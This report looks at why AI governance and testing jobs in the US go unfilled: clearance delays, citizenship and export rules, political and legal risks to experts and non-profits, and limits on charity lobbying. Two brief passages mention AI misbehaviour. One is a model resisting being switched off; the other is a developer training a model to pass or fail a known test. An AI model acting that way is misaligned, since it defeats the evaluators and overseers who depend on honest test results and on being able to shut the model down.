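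The software meant to speed up vetting is years late, and lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main reason. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016, after hackers compromised the vetting files of more than 22 million people, and planned to finish in 2019. By 2024 it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and on keeping the old ones running. It then paused the project and changed its approach. It now expects to finish development in 2027 and to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. GAO considers the cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, partly because managers haven't identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late.

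Many people can start work before the final decision. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of the workers it covers begin after a preliminary check of their form, fingerprints and some records. Only about half of agencies supplied data, and the estimate includes jobs far less sensitive than testing AI models for an intelligence agency. Candidates whose forms raise questions, such as those with many foreign contacts, are also the least likely to start early.

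Somebody who already has a clearance can move into a post much faster. Within the Defense Department, accepting a worker whom another part of the department has already vetted takes about two days. An employer in a hurry can therefore recruit people who are already cleared, and higher pay helps. In a 2026 survey by ClearanceJobs, 43 per cent of recruiters named higher compensation as a reason cleared candidates turn down offers. But hiring a cleared engineer from another government project only moves the vacancy to that project. Nearly a fifth of the recruiters reported that it takes more than 100 days to fill posts that require a Top Secret clearance, access to compartmented information and the most extensive polygraph test.

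### What citizenship rules exclude

DCSA doesn't grant ordinary clearances to foreign citizens. In rare circumstances they may receive a Limited Access Authorization, which gives restricted access to classified information. An American university or company can employ a French or Indian researcher with the right visa, but usually can't put that researcher on classified work.

The number of AI experts this excludes is hard to estimate. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by CSET, the Georgetown technology policy centre, that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share without citizenship must be lower, because some of them have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. If half of this group were citizens, for example, the rule would exclude about 35 per cent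 of leading US-based researchers.

Citizenship doesn't guarantee access either. Some agencies require a polygraph test, and some don't accept people with foreign-born relatives for certain programmes. An American with a Top Secret clearance could be ineligible for such a programme because their mother was born in Seoul. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) adds that standards on past drug use may disqualify or discourage candidates, particularly those from Silicon Valley.

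Nationality can limit who does the work even when it isn't classified. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

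That restriction was short-lived, but the law creates a lasting difficulty for companies that test models for dangerous capabilities. If a tester gets weapons information out of a model, that information could itself be controlled technology. For some military information, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects that companies may have to keep Chinese employees away from certain chemical, biological and nuclear tests. China is also the largest foreign source of elite AI researchers, and 38 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree there.

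### How the June 2026 order moved testing behind closed doors

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well an AI model can hack. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The three agencies must consult NIST, the parent agency of CAISSI, but NIST doesn't share control.

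The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order forbids turning this into a compulsory licence.

The order does not specify who needs a clearance, but anyone who works with the classified tests will need one. Suppose, using invented figures, 1,000 people in the United States could usefully check a test of hacking ability, and 600 of them are citizens. All 1,000 can look for mistakes if the test is public, but classifying it would exclude the 400 who are not citizens. If 60 of the citizens already have the right clearance, only those 60 could join at short notice, and only if an agency agreed they needed to see the test. The other 540 would each need a sponsor and then several months of vetting.

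These delays matter because the government may have only 30 days with each model. Top Secret vetting for contractors takes eight times that long on average. If an agency learns on the first day that it needs an outside power grid expert who has no clearance, the 30 days will probably end long before the vetting does.

The order affects CAISI's own staff less, since they already have to be American citizens. ExecutiveGov reported that the centre's agreements with developers, which NIST announced before the order, supported testing in classified environments. CAISI also runs a joint testing taskforce that includes the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

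University researchers, independent evaluators and foreign institutes stand to lose more. Until June they could read the centre's assessments and check the reasoning. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that the halt to publication would last while officials carried out the order. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and publish where possible. He argued that open findings help researchers outside government, and that the centre's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

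There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. Attackers could learn from a detailed test of how to attack a power company's network, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass or fail the test. The NSA can staff much of this work itself because it has many cyber experts with clearances. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the agency's technical cyber staff as among the deepest in government.

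The main drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can catch errors. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that a developer can't see or contest the benchmark that decides its model's status (Breaking Defense, 2026). Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, so they would provide a second opinion much sooner than a new organisation that still needed clearance.

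It is still unclear how far the shift has gone. The White House finished its testing framework by the August deadline but would not disclose who had seen it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late August an NSA official wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One found no confirmation that companies had begun to supply any under the new programme (*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

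Some testing also remains public. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so the order doesn't require secrecy for tests of biological or chemical risks. In October the company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). That month CAISSI and the NSA also jointly issued public advice on preparing for AI incidents (NSA, 2026). People without clearances can still contribute to such work.

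### Mandarin and experience of China

Few AI governance posts strictly require a foreign language. Most of those that do concern China, the country besides the United States that an agreement on advanced AI would most need. The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows 88 weeks, or about 2,200 class hours, for an English speaker to reach a professional level in Mandarin, about three times as many weeks as for Spanish. Someone studying Mandarin for ten hours a week alongside a job would need more than four years.

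AI translation now replaces much of this language study for people who only need to read. An analyst who knows no Chinese can read a draft regulation or a company's safety policy within minutes of its publication, and ask a fluent colleague to check the important passages. Some ambiguities still require someone who knows the language. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". An English translation usually has to choose one, but a negotiator may need to know that the original could mean either.

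Software can also interpret at formal meetings, where diplomats have long relied on interpreters. It is less useful in informal conversation, such as over dinner, when a Chinese scientist is deciding whether to trust an American colleague with an honest opinion. That trust usually comes from years of acquaintance, and often from living in China.

Living in China can make a person harder to vet, though. US investigators can't easily interview a former landlord in Beijing. DCSA lists extensive overseas activities among the most common causes of delay, and advises applicants to name people in the United States who can confirm what they did abroad. An American who spent five years at a university in Beijing may have few such people to name.

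The adjudicator then has to apply the guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference. The first covers the risk that another government could pressure candidates or divide their loyalties, for instance through relatives, friends or property abroad. The second covers actions that suggest a candidate puts another country's interests before those of the United States. Adjudicators are supposed to weigh a person's whole life, including anything that reduces the concern, so neither guideline bars everyone who has lived in China.

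An agency might need someone to help verify an agreement with China on AI chips. One candidate is an analyst in Washington who has studied Chinese policy in translation and has never lived abroad. Another is an American engineer who worked in Shenzhen for six years, married there and still exchanges messages with former colleagues at a Chinese chip company. The analyst will probably get a clearance sooner, even though the engineer probably knows far more about how a factory might hide chips from inspectors.

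The agency may never find out whether the engineer would have passed. National Security Law Firm explains that employers prefer candidates who look likely to get a clearance, because a failed application causes delays and puts contracts at risk. If employers don't sponsor people because of their Chinese connections, those people won't appear in any count of clearance refusals. The barrier could be larger than refusal rates suggest, although some of these candidates may also have been weaker in other ways.

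A clearance can also make it harder for people to keep the expertise that got them hired. Cleared staff have to report foreign travel and close, continuing contacts with foreign citizens. An engineer who used to talk freely with friends in Shenzhen may talk to them less to avoid trouble, and they may become wary of someone who works for an American security agency.

Splitting the job between two people only partly helps. A China specialist without a clearance can interview Chinese engineers and pass on what they say to a cleared analyst. But if a classified satellite image shows that an engineer is lying, the analyst can't tell the specialist which claim to question at the next meeting.

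### What money can change

The government could shorten the wait by hiring more people to vet candidates, provided it assigned them to the right stage. Halving the average investigation time for a contractor's Top Secret clearance would cut the total from 243 days to about 195, while halving adjudication time would cut it to 180. Hiring only investigators might send adjudicators files faster than they could review them.

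Vetting people in advance would save more time in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve of cleared AI experts who would train together and could join the government briefly during a crisis. In a June 2026 national security memorandum, President Trump told the government's personnel office to create a similar pool, as Horizon describes. The government could also sign contracts beforehand with organisations that already have clearances. Experts the institute interviewed estimated that an agency could then order work within a few weeks, or two months at most, whereas setting up a new contract takes several months or more.

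Donors can't hire government investigators, but they can fund a non-profit to employ candidates on unclassified research while they wait for clearance. At $150,000 a year, 243 days of salary would cost about $100,000. Donors could also pay for full-time Mandarin study. At the same salary, 88 weeks would cost about $254,000 before tuition, so this makes sense only for someone likely to use the language for years. For experts who can't get a clearance, donors could create work by funding public tests of AI models.

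Funding a secure building helps only if an agency wants the organisation's work enough to sponsor it. Even then, the adjudicator may refuse a clearance to the person the building was meant for. A foreign researcher who hopes to qualify by becoming a US citizen must usually hold permanent residence for five years before applying, or three if married to a citizen, and a higher salary doesn't shorten the wait.

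## How do political and reputational risks keep people away?

An expert who can get a clearance and will accept government pay may still decide that a job in AI governance is too risky. The White House might remove the expert in the first week because it objects to a former employer. An expert who joins an advocacy group instead may face a congressional investigation or a subpoena for private emails. Anyone who says openly that AI could kill everyone may lose invitations to meetings with officials. Money helps with some of these risks much more than with others.

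### Losing a post over a former employer

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run its AI testing centre, then called CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. Within days the department dropped him and picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term.

Officials said little about the reason. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said only that the department had decided to go another way. The department's public statement praised Fall's scientific leadership and did not mention Anthropic.

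The explanation involving Anthropic comes from the press. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the government asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for the company. Accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the job. Mitchell wrote that the department chose Fall while Burns was still onboarding, but the Associated Press story carried by ABC News describes a director whom the government hired and then fired.

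The Post's explanation is plausible because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". But the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model that month, so if the Post is right, the administration was more willing to use the company's model than to employ someone who used to work there.

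Fall's departure looks different, since none of the news reports cited here links it to Fall's past associations. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official saying the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary, but in April the department had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning a time limit. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that the administration had not disclosed why Fall left. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) mentions the June export controls on Anthropic's models as background but offers no evidence that they caused the resignation.

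The department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Nearly 16 weeks later, on 8 November, the centre still had no permanent head, and Arvind Raman was running both it and its parent agency, NIST.

By then the White House was taking more control of the centre. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a White House official explained the plan to move three senior staff to the White House by pointing to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The official also wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said that about six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. That would be around the time Burns left.

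Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for current staff. Some critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress test results to please the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

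People may have wanted the job during the long vacancy. Raman was already reviewing candidates in July, and the administration may have been undecided about who should control the centre. But anyone now offered the post knows that one predecessor lasted days and another three months.

Uncertainty about which employers are acceptable could deter more people than an outright ban on one of them would. In an invented example, 50 people are qualified to run the centre, and 30 of them have worked for an AI company, including 12 for Anthropic. A clear rule against former Anthropic staff would leave 38 candidates. If nobody knows which company the president will quarrel with next year, all 30 have reason to hesitate, leaving only 20 without that worry.

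Experience at an AI company has not automatically disqualified people from working at the centre. Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. The risk is probably greatest for the director, whose appointment attracts the most political attention, and much smaller for an engineer who tests models.

### Do donors' links to officials create a conflict of interest?

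Ties to a former donor can cause a person as much trouble as ties to a former employer. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70 per cent of AI safety funding in 2025, so most experienced people in the field have probably worked somewhere that took its money, even if they have never met anyone who works at Coefficient Giving.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) describes records that the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law. They show how Jason Matheny, the founder of CSET at Georgetown University, hired Ben Buchanan, a senior member of CSET's staff, as an AI adviser for the Biden White House. Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Buchanan came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying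 his salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

The critics' argument has several steps:

1. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. This was almost all of its funding.
2. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's two main donors, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021.
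3. At the White House, Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China.
4. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place.

Critics conclude that a donor's money helped put people in government who then made policies that suited a company the donor partly owned.

The documents show who hired and paid Buchanan, but not that a donor influenced his advice. Anthropic's letter came years after he joined the White House, and many national security officials supported chip controls for their own reasons. Taxpayers covered his salary while he worked at the White House, because the government reimbursed Georgetown. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

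Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts.

The critics' concern is still reasonable, because an official who expects to return to a donor-funded institute has some incentive to stay on good terms with the donor, even if the donor never asks for anything.

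Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had pursued the same issue in 2024. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, the White House had announced that agencies had completed every action required by Biden's AI order, although they had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suspected that staff on outside payrolls had done part of the work, and wrote to four agencies to find out. He argued that such staff might shape policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

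Horizon has faced similar criticism over its fellows in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. One of its fellows worked for Senator Jim Banks, who later introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funders.

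Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows work on. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is fairly good evidence that Horizon does not select people for their opinions, but it doesn't fully answer Stretton, because a donor interested in AI policy may benefit from having more AI specialists in Congress whatever their views.

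So far the criticism has not closed this route into government, since offices of both parties have accepted fellows. But it may hurt fellows' careers later. Someone who took Horizon's money at 25 will still have it on their record at 40, when a president of either party is considering them for a senior post.

### Investigations and subpoenas

People who work outside government can still be investigated. The clearest case involving a group that works on catastrophic risk is that of GovAI, an AI governance research centre based in Britain. In late 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to examine whether GovAI had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. This law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign organisation or government to register and disclose what they do.

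The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) lists Cruz's objections to GovAI, whose staff had met policymakers in Washington, answered federal requests for comment, spoken at a Senate forum and helped organise a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Nearly every policy research organisation does this kind of work, so the complaint depended on GovAI being foreign. Cruz described its American branch as a shell with a "virtual office". His letter also claimed that GovAI seemed to focus on left-wing social policy, which is a poor description of a group best known for its work on frontier AI.

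A group that registers as a foreign agent can keep working, but it takes on more paperwork and a label that would worry many American officials. A researcher who hopes to work in national security might avoid even a short fellowship at such a group.

In a letter of 21 July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American policy on AI infrastructure and technology (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). Their evidence came largely from reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and concerned Chinese and Russian state media, campaigns against data centres, and a network of socialist groups linked to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China. The letter has less to do with catastrophic risk than its subject suggests. The members named no group that works on catastrophic risk, and they also complained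 that foreign media opposed American export controls, which many people in AI safety support.

But the request asks the department to check whether "any organizations" that advocate on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. That could include a group that receives British money and argues for tracking chips.

American groups with no foreign link have also faced investigations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* concerns the Future of Privacy Forum, which Cruz accused of using federal grants to promote state AI laws. The group works mainly on privacy, so its case is better evidence about the risk of AI advocacy in general than about the risk of working on catastrophic threats.

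The best documented legal pressure on AI safety advocates came from a company, OpenAI. In 2025 it subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company.

Encode had three full-time staff and was supporting SB 53, a California bill to make large AI companies more transparent and protect whistleblowers. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in August, one for Encode and one for him personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered the personal one to his home as he was sitting down to dinner.

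*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, is highly critical of OpenAI but reproduces all nine requests in full. Most concern Musk or the dispute over OpenAI's structure. One is for the identity of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates. Another is for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, which would have included Calvin's private messages to legislators.

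Tyler Johnston was the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), someone came to his door with legal papers on the evening of 19 August. Johnston said the demand covered, in practice, every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

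Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a routine part of litigation. He argued that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing Encode. He said that lawyers usually begin with broad requests and then negotiate narrower ones, and that sheriff's deputies often deliver legal papers as a second job. According to The Decoder, he also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only suggested ways to align it with other rules.

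This explanation fits the requests about Musk, but it fits the request about SB 53 much less well, because SB 53 was a transparency bill that had nothing to do with his lawsuit. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's efforts on both the lawsuit and the bill, which suggests the company's interest went beyond the case. The explanation is weaker still for Johnston, who was not involved in the litigation and says he has never taken money from Musk. None of this proves Calvin's belief that OpenAI meant to frighten its critics.

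The subpoenas did not stop either group. Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over private communications and, he says, never received a reply. The governor signed SB 53. But Calvin called the period the most stressful of his professional life, and Johnston thought the demand might have worked on someone less experienced or more easily intimidated.

Johnston also had trouble buying insurance. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands* that brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after news of the subpoena spread. Without insurance, a small group may have to choose between saying less and risking a lawsuit it can't afford.

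### Do groups hide their views on extinction?

Many people who work on AI governance think AI could cause human extinction, but their public reports often discuss only cybersecurity, fraud or child safety. Some do this because they work on those problems. Others may fear that officials will stop listening if they mention extinction.

The head of a French AI safety think tank claims that this kind of self-censorship is common. In their experience, almost all think tanks whose staff talk freely about extinction in private obscure the subject in public. Their own think tank once removed the risks page from its website after someone advised that this would make it look more like an established institution, a decision the head now regrets.

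For example, about ten organisations sent a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines", or limits that AI developers must never cross, but the submission referred to unacceptable risks without naming any, even cyberattacks. The drafters hoped it would give them access to officials, and worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. The French think tank spent two weeks arguing for a list of risks, then refused to sign and sent its own submission.

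This account comes from one participant who wants the field to spend more on advocacy, and other signatories might describe the decision differently. Signing a call for red lines also doesn't prove that someone expects extinction. But the participant describes the other side's reasons sympathetically and admits having done the same thing, which makes the account more credible.

A count of submissions to the United Nations' dialogue on AI governance is weaker evidence. Of 1,534 submissions, about 7 per cent discussed loss of control in some form and fewer than 1 per cent explicitly mentioned extinction or similar catastrophes. Most of the organisations that took part probably work on other subjects and aren't withholding views about these risks.

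There is some evidence that speaking openly about advanced AI can draw political attacks or damage a person's credibility. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, publicly accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would benefit the company (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). The policy analyst Dean Ball has reported that international officials often consider talk of human-level AI impolite and slightly discrediting, because they associate it with American dominance. But Ball changed some minds at a summit in Delhi by bringing a report.

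Anthropic's later experience shows that public criticism doesn't always end access to government. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes Anthropic as the loudest of the leading AI companies on safety. In June, three days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the company's technical staff had a meeting planned with the department. The CIA and the White House science adviser also had meetings scheduled.

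A small charity can't expect the same treatment, because Anthropic makes models that the government wants to use. No one can tell how much of the company's trouble came from its warnings, because it had also fought with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, and Axios's sources partly blamed a clash of personalities.

ControlAI, a British non-profit that warns bluntly about extinction, is a fairer test of whether bluntness loses a group access to politicians. One employee, working alone in Canada, persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on the risks of superintelligence followed. In the United States, 39 members of Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. Politicians who already talk about the subject are unlikely to shut out an adviser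 for raising it. But these examples are successes, and a group that lost access after a blunt meeting may never find out why.

*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which the Republican senator defends CAISI's published evaluations only on grounds of competitiveness and security. The letter shows that a Republican will defend public safety testing, and it gives some support to advisers who prefer to argue for testing on those grounds. It mentions neither extinction nor loss of control, so it is not evidence that advisers can safely be candid about those risks.

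Arguing only on those grounds can cause trouble later. An official who supports tests because Chinese models are insecure has no obvious reason to pay for testing whether an American model would resist being switched off. If the budget shrinks, that test may be cut first because nobody in the office knows what it was for.

Suppose a cautious adviser gets 100 meetings a year, and 2 per cent of the officials come away understanding the risk of losing control of AI. A blunt adviser gets fewer meetings, but 10 per cent of the officials come away understanding it. With more than 20 meetings, the blunt adviser gets the risk across to more officials. These percentages are made up, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The calculation also ignores other goals, such as passing a useful law that does not depend on an official's views about extinction.

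Organisations can divide the work. A think tank with good contacts can arrange a meeting and invite an independent scientist to explain the worst risks, while an advocacy group campaigns openly. This works less well for individuals, because employers can look up what they said years ago. Someone who has called for a halt to AI development in a popular video may find it hard to move to a cautious think tank or a government office. A researcher who took the job because of extinction risk may also not want to spend years avoiding the word "extinction".

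### What money can cover

Legal costs are the easiest of these risks to cover. Suppose, again using invented figures, that a broad subpoena costs $100,000 to answer and that each of 40 advocacy groups has a one in 20 chance of receiving one in a given year. A shared legal defence fund would pay out $200,000 a year on average, or $5,000 per group. It would need larger reserves because subpoenas can arrive together. If seven groups received one in the same lawsuit, as happened in 2025, the fund would need $700,000 at once, which is less than 0.04 per cent of what AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

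Donors could also promise to cover claims when insurers refuse. With a lawyer already on call, a group could object to an unreasonable request quickly instead of spending weeks finding help. But someone like Johnston, who runs a group alone, would still have to search his messages and talk to the lawyer, and the rest of his work would stop in the meantime.

Income after a dismissal is harder to arrange. Many donors could easily afford six months' pay at the top of CAISI's range, which is $98,600, but promising it before someone takes the job might break the ban on outside pay for officials. A donor could more safely offer an ordinary research grant after the official has left, although a candidate could not rely on getting one. An expert who sold shares to take the job may lose far more than salary if the shares then rise, and few charities would want to compensate a millionaire for that.

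Universities can offer experts better protection by holding their jobs open while they serve in government, but this can also make the experts look less independent. Buchanan was on leave from a professorship at Georgetown, so he had a job to return to if the White House no longer wanted him. Critics objected to this link with a donor-funded institution.

More money from the same donors can make this suspicion worse. In 2025 Sacks argued that Open Philanthropy's funding had done more than warn the public about AI. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. If a funder doubles the number of fellows it pays for in Congress, critics can list twice as many names, even if every fellow gives honest advice. A legal defence fund could have the same problem, since the subpoena to Encode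 asked for all of its donors.

Paying for publicity involves a similar trade-off. ControlAI pays popular video creators to talk about the danger of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a single paid collaboration received 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 combined. The money bought a larger audience, but it also allows an opponent to tell viewers that somebody paid for the warning.

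In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally if the shares rise, but critics can still point out that the charity does. This problem may grow, because much of the expected new money for AI safety depends on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Groups that use this money to argue for rules on AI companies will have to explain why their donors own shares in two of them.

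It would be harder to claim that one billionaire controls the field if funding came from many unrelated donors and every large gift were disclosed. For people who work in government, the simplest remedy is a public salary. Congress could pay 15 fellows itself for about $1.4 million a year, based on Horizon's junior rate of $95,000 each, including benefits.

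## What may charitable money legally pay for?

Some advocacy jobs stay empty because the money on offer can't legally pay for them. An American donor who wants a tax deduction has to give to a charity, and US tax law limits how much the charity can spend on lobbying and bars it from spending anything to get a candidate elected. Donors who accept these limits usually give through a public charity or a private foundation, and those who want more political freedom can use a social welfare organisation.

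| | Public charity | Private foundation | Social welfare organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section of the tax code | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) |
| Lobbying | Within limits | Heavily taxed | Unlimited |
| Campaigning for candidates | Banned | Banned | Allowed if it isn't the main activity |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | Yes, with tighter limits | No |
| Must name its donors publicly | No | Yes | No |

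A charity lobbies directly when it gives legislators or their staff its view of specific legislation. It does grassroots lobbying when it gives the public that view and encourages people to act on it, for example by printing a senator's phone number. Alliance for Justice's guide for non-profits, *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?*, counts budgets, votes to confirm officials, and proposals that nobody has yet written down as specific legislation. Asking Congress to give CAISI more money is therefore lobbying even if no bill exists.

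### How much can a public charity spend on lobbying?

The older limit, the "substantial part test", dates from 1934. A charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying makes up a substantial part of its activities, but nobody knows exactly how much that is. Manny (2012), in *Nonprofit Legislative Speech*, reports that a court in 1955 accepted less than 5 per cent of a charity's time and effort as insubstantial. Later courts preferred to weigh all the circumstances. A charity that loses its exemption this way also owes a tax of 5 per cent of that year's lobbying spending. Manny argues that the vagueness scares careful charities away from lawful lobbying and does little to stop those that abuse the rules.

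Most public charities can choose a clearer rule, the expenditure test in section 501(h), by sending the tax authority a one-page form. The charity then gets a lobbying allowance based on its annual spending for charitable purposes. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the allowance is 20 per cent of the first $500,000, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. For a charity that spends $5 million a year, this gives:

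$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $175,000 = $400,000

No more than a quarter of the allowance, in this case $100,000, can go on appeals to the public.

| Charity's annual spending | Lobbying allowance | Maximum for appeals to the public | Allowance as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | 20 per cent |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | $56,250 | 15 per cent |
| $5 million | $400,000 | $100,000 | 8 per cent |
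| $17 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 5.9 per cent |
| $30 million | $1 million | $250,000 | 3.3 per cent |

The cap takes effect at $17 million of spending, so a charity that grows from $17 million to $34 million can't spend any more on lobbying, whereas one that grows from $5 million to $10 million can spend another $250,000. Six independent charities spending $5 million each can lobby for a total of $2.4 million, while a single charity spending $30 million is limited to $1 million. A charity that large might be allowed more under the older test, since 5 per cent of $30 million is $1.5 million, but it couldn't be sure that a court would accept this. Manny would let public charities lobby without limit or, failing that, abolish the cap and the sliding scale.

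The penalty for a small overrun is mild. A charity that exceeds its lobbying allowance owes a 25 per cent tax on the excess, so one that spent $500,000 against a $400,000 allowance would pay $25,000. A charity risks losing its tax exemption only if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period.

A $400,000 allowance can also cover more work than it seems to, because only spending counts toward it. Suppose each employee costs $200,000 a year, including overheads. The allowance would cover two full-time lobbyists, or the lobbying done by 20 policy staff who each spend a tenth of their time on it. If an unpaid expert visits a senator on the charity's behalf, only the cost of preparing and arranging the visit counts.

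These limits don't explain much of why AI safety groups lobby so little. A public charity spending only $3.2 million a year could lawfully have matched the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on federal lobbying in 2025. Fifty charities with budgets of $5 million each could together spend $20 million a year on lobbying. But a charity has to know about the expenditure test to use it, and Manny cites evidence that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities had chosen it by 2012.

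### Policy work that isn't lobbying

Much of what AI governance groups do falls outside the definition of lobbying, so a charity can do as much of it as it can afford.

| Not lobbying | Lobbying |
|---|---|
| Telling the Commerce Department what a new rule on AI testing should require | Asking a senator to vote for a bill that requires AI testing |
| Publishing a balanced report that recommends the bill | Publishing a leaflet that recommends the bill and tells readers to call their senator |
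| Supporting the bill in reply to a committee's written request for advice | Supporting the bill in reply to a question from one senator's aide |
| Publishing an article on the dangers of AI that mentions no legislation | Sending a committee unrequested testimony in favour of the bill |

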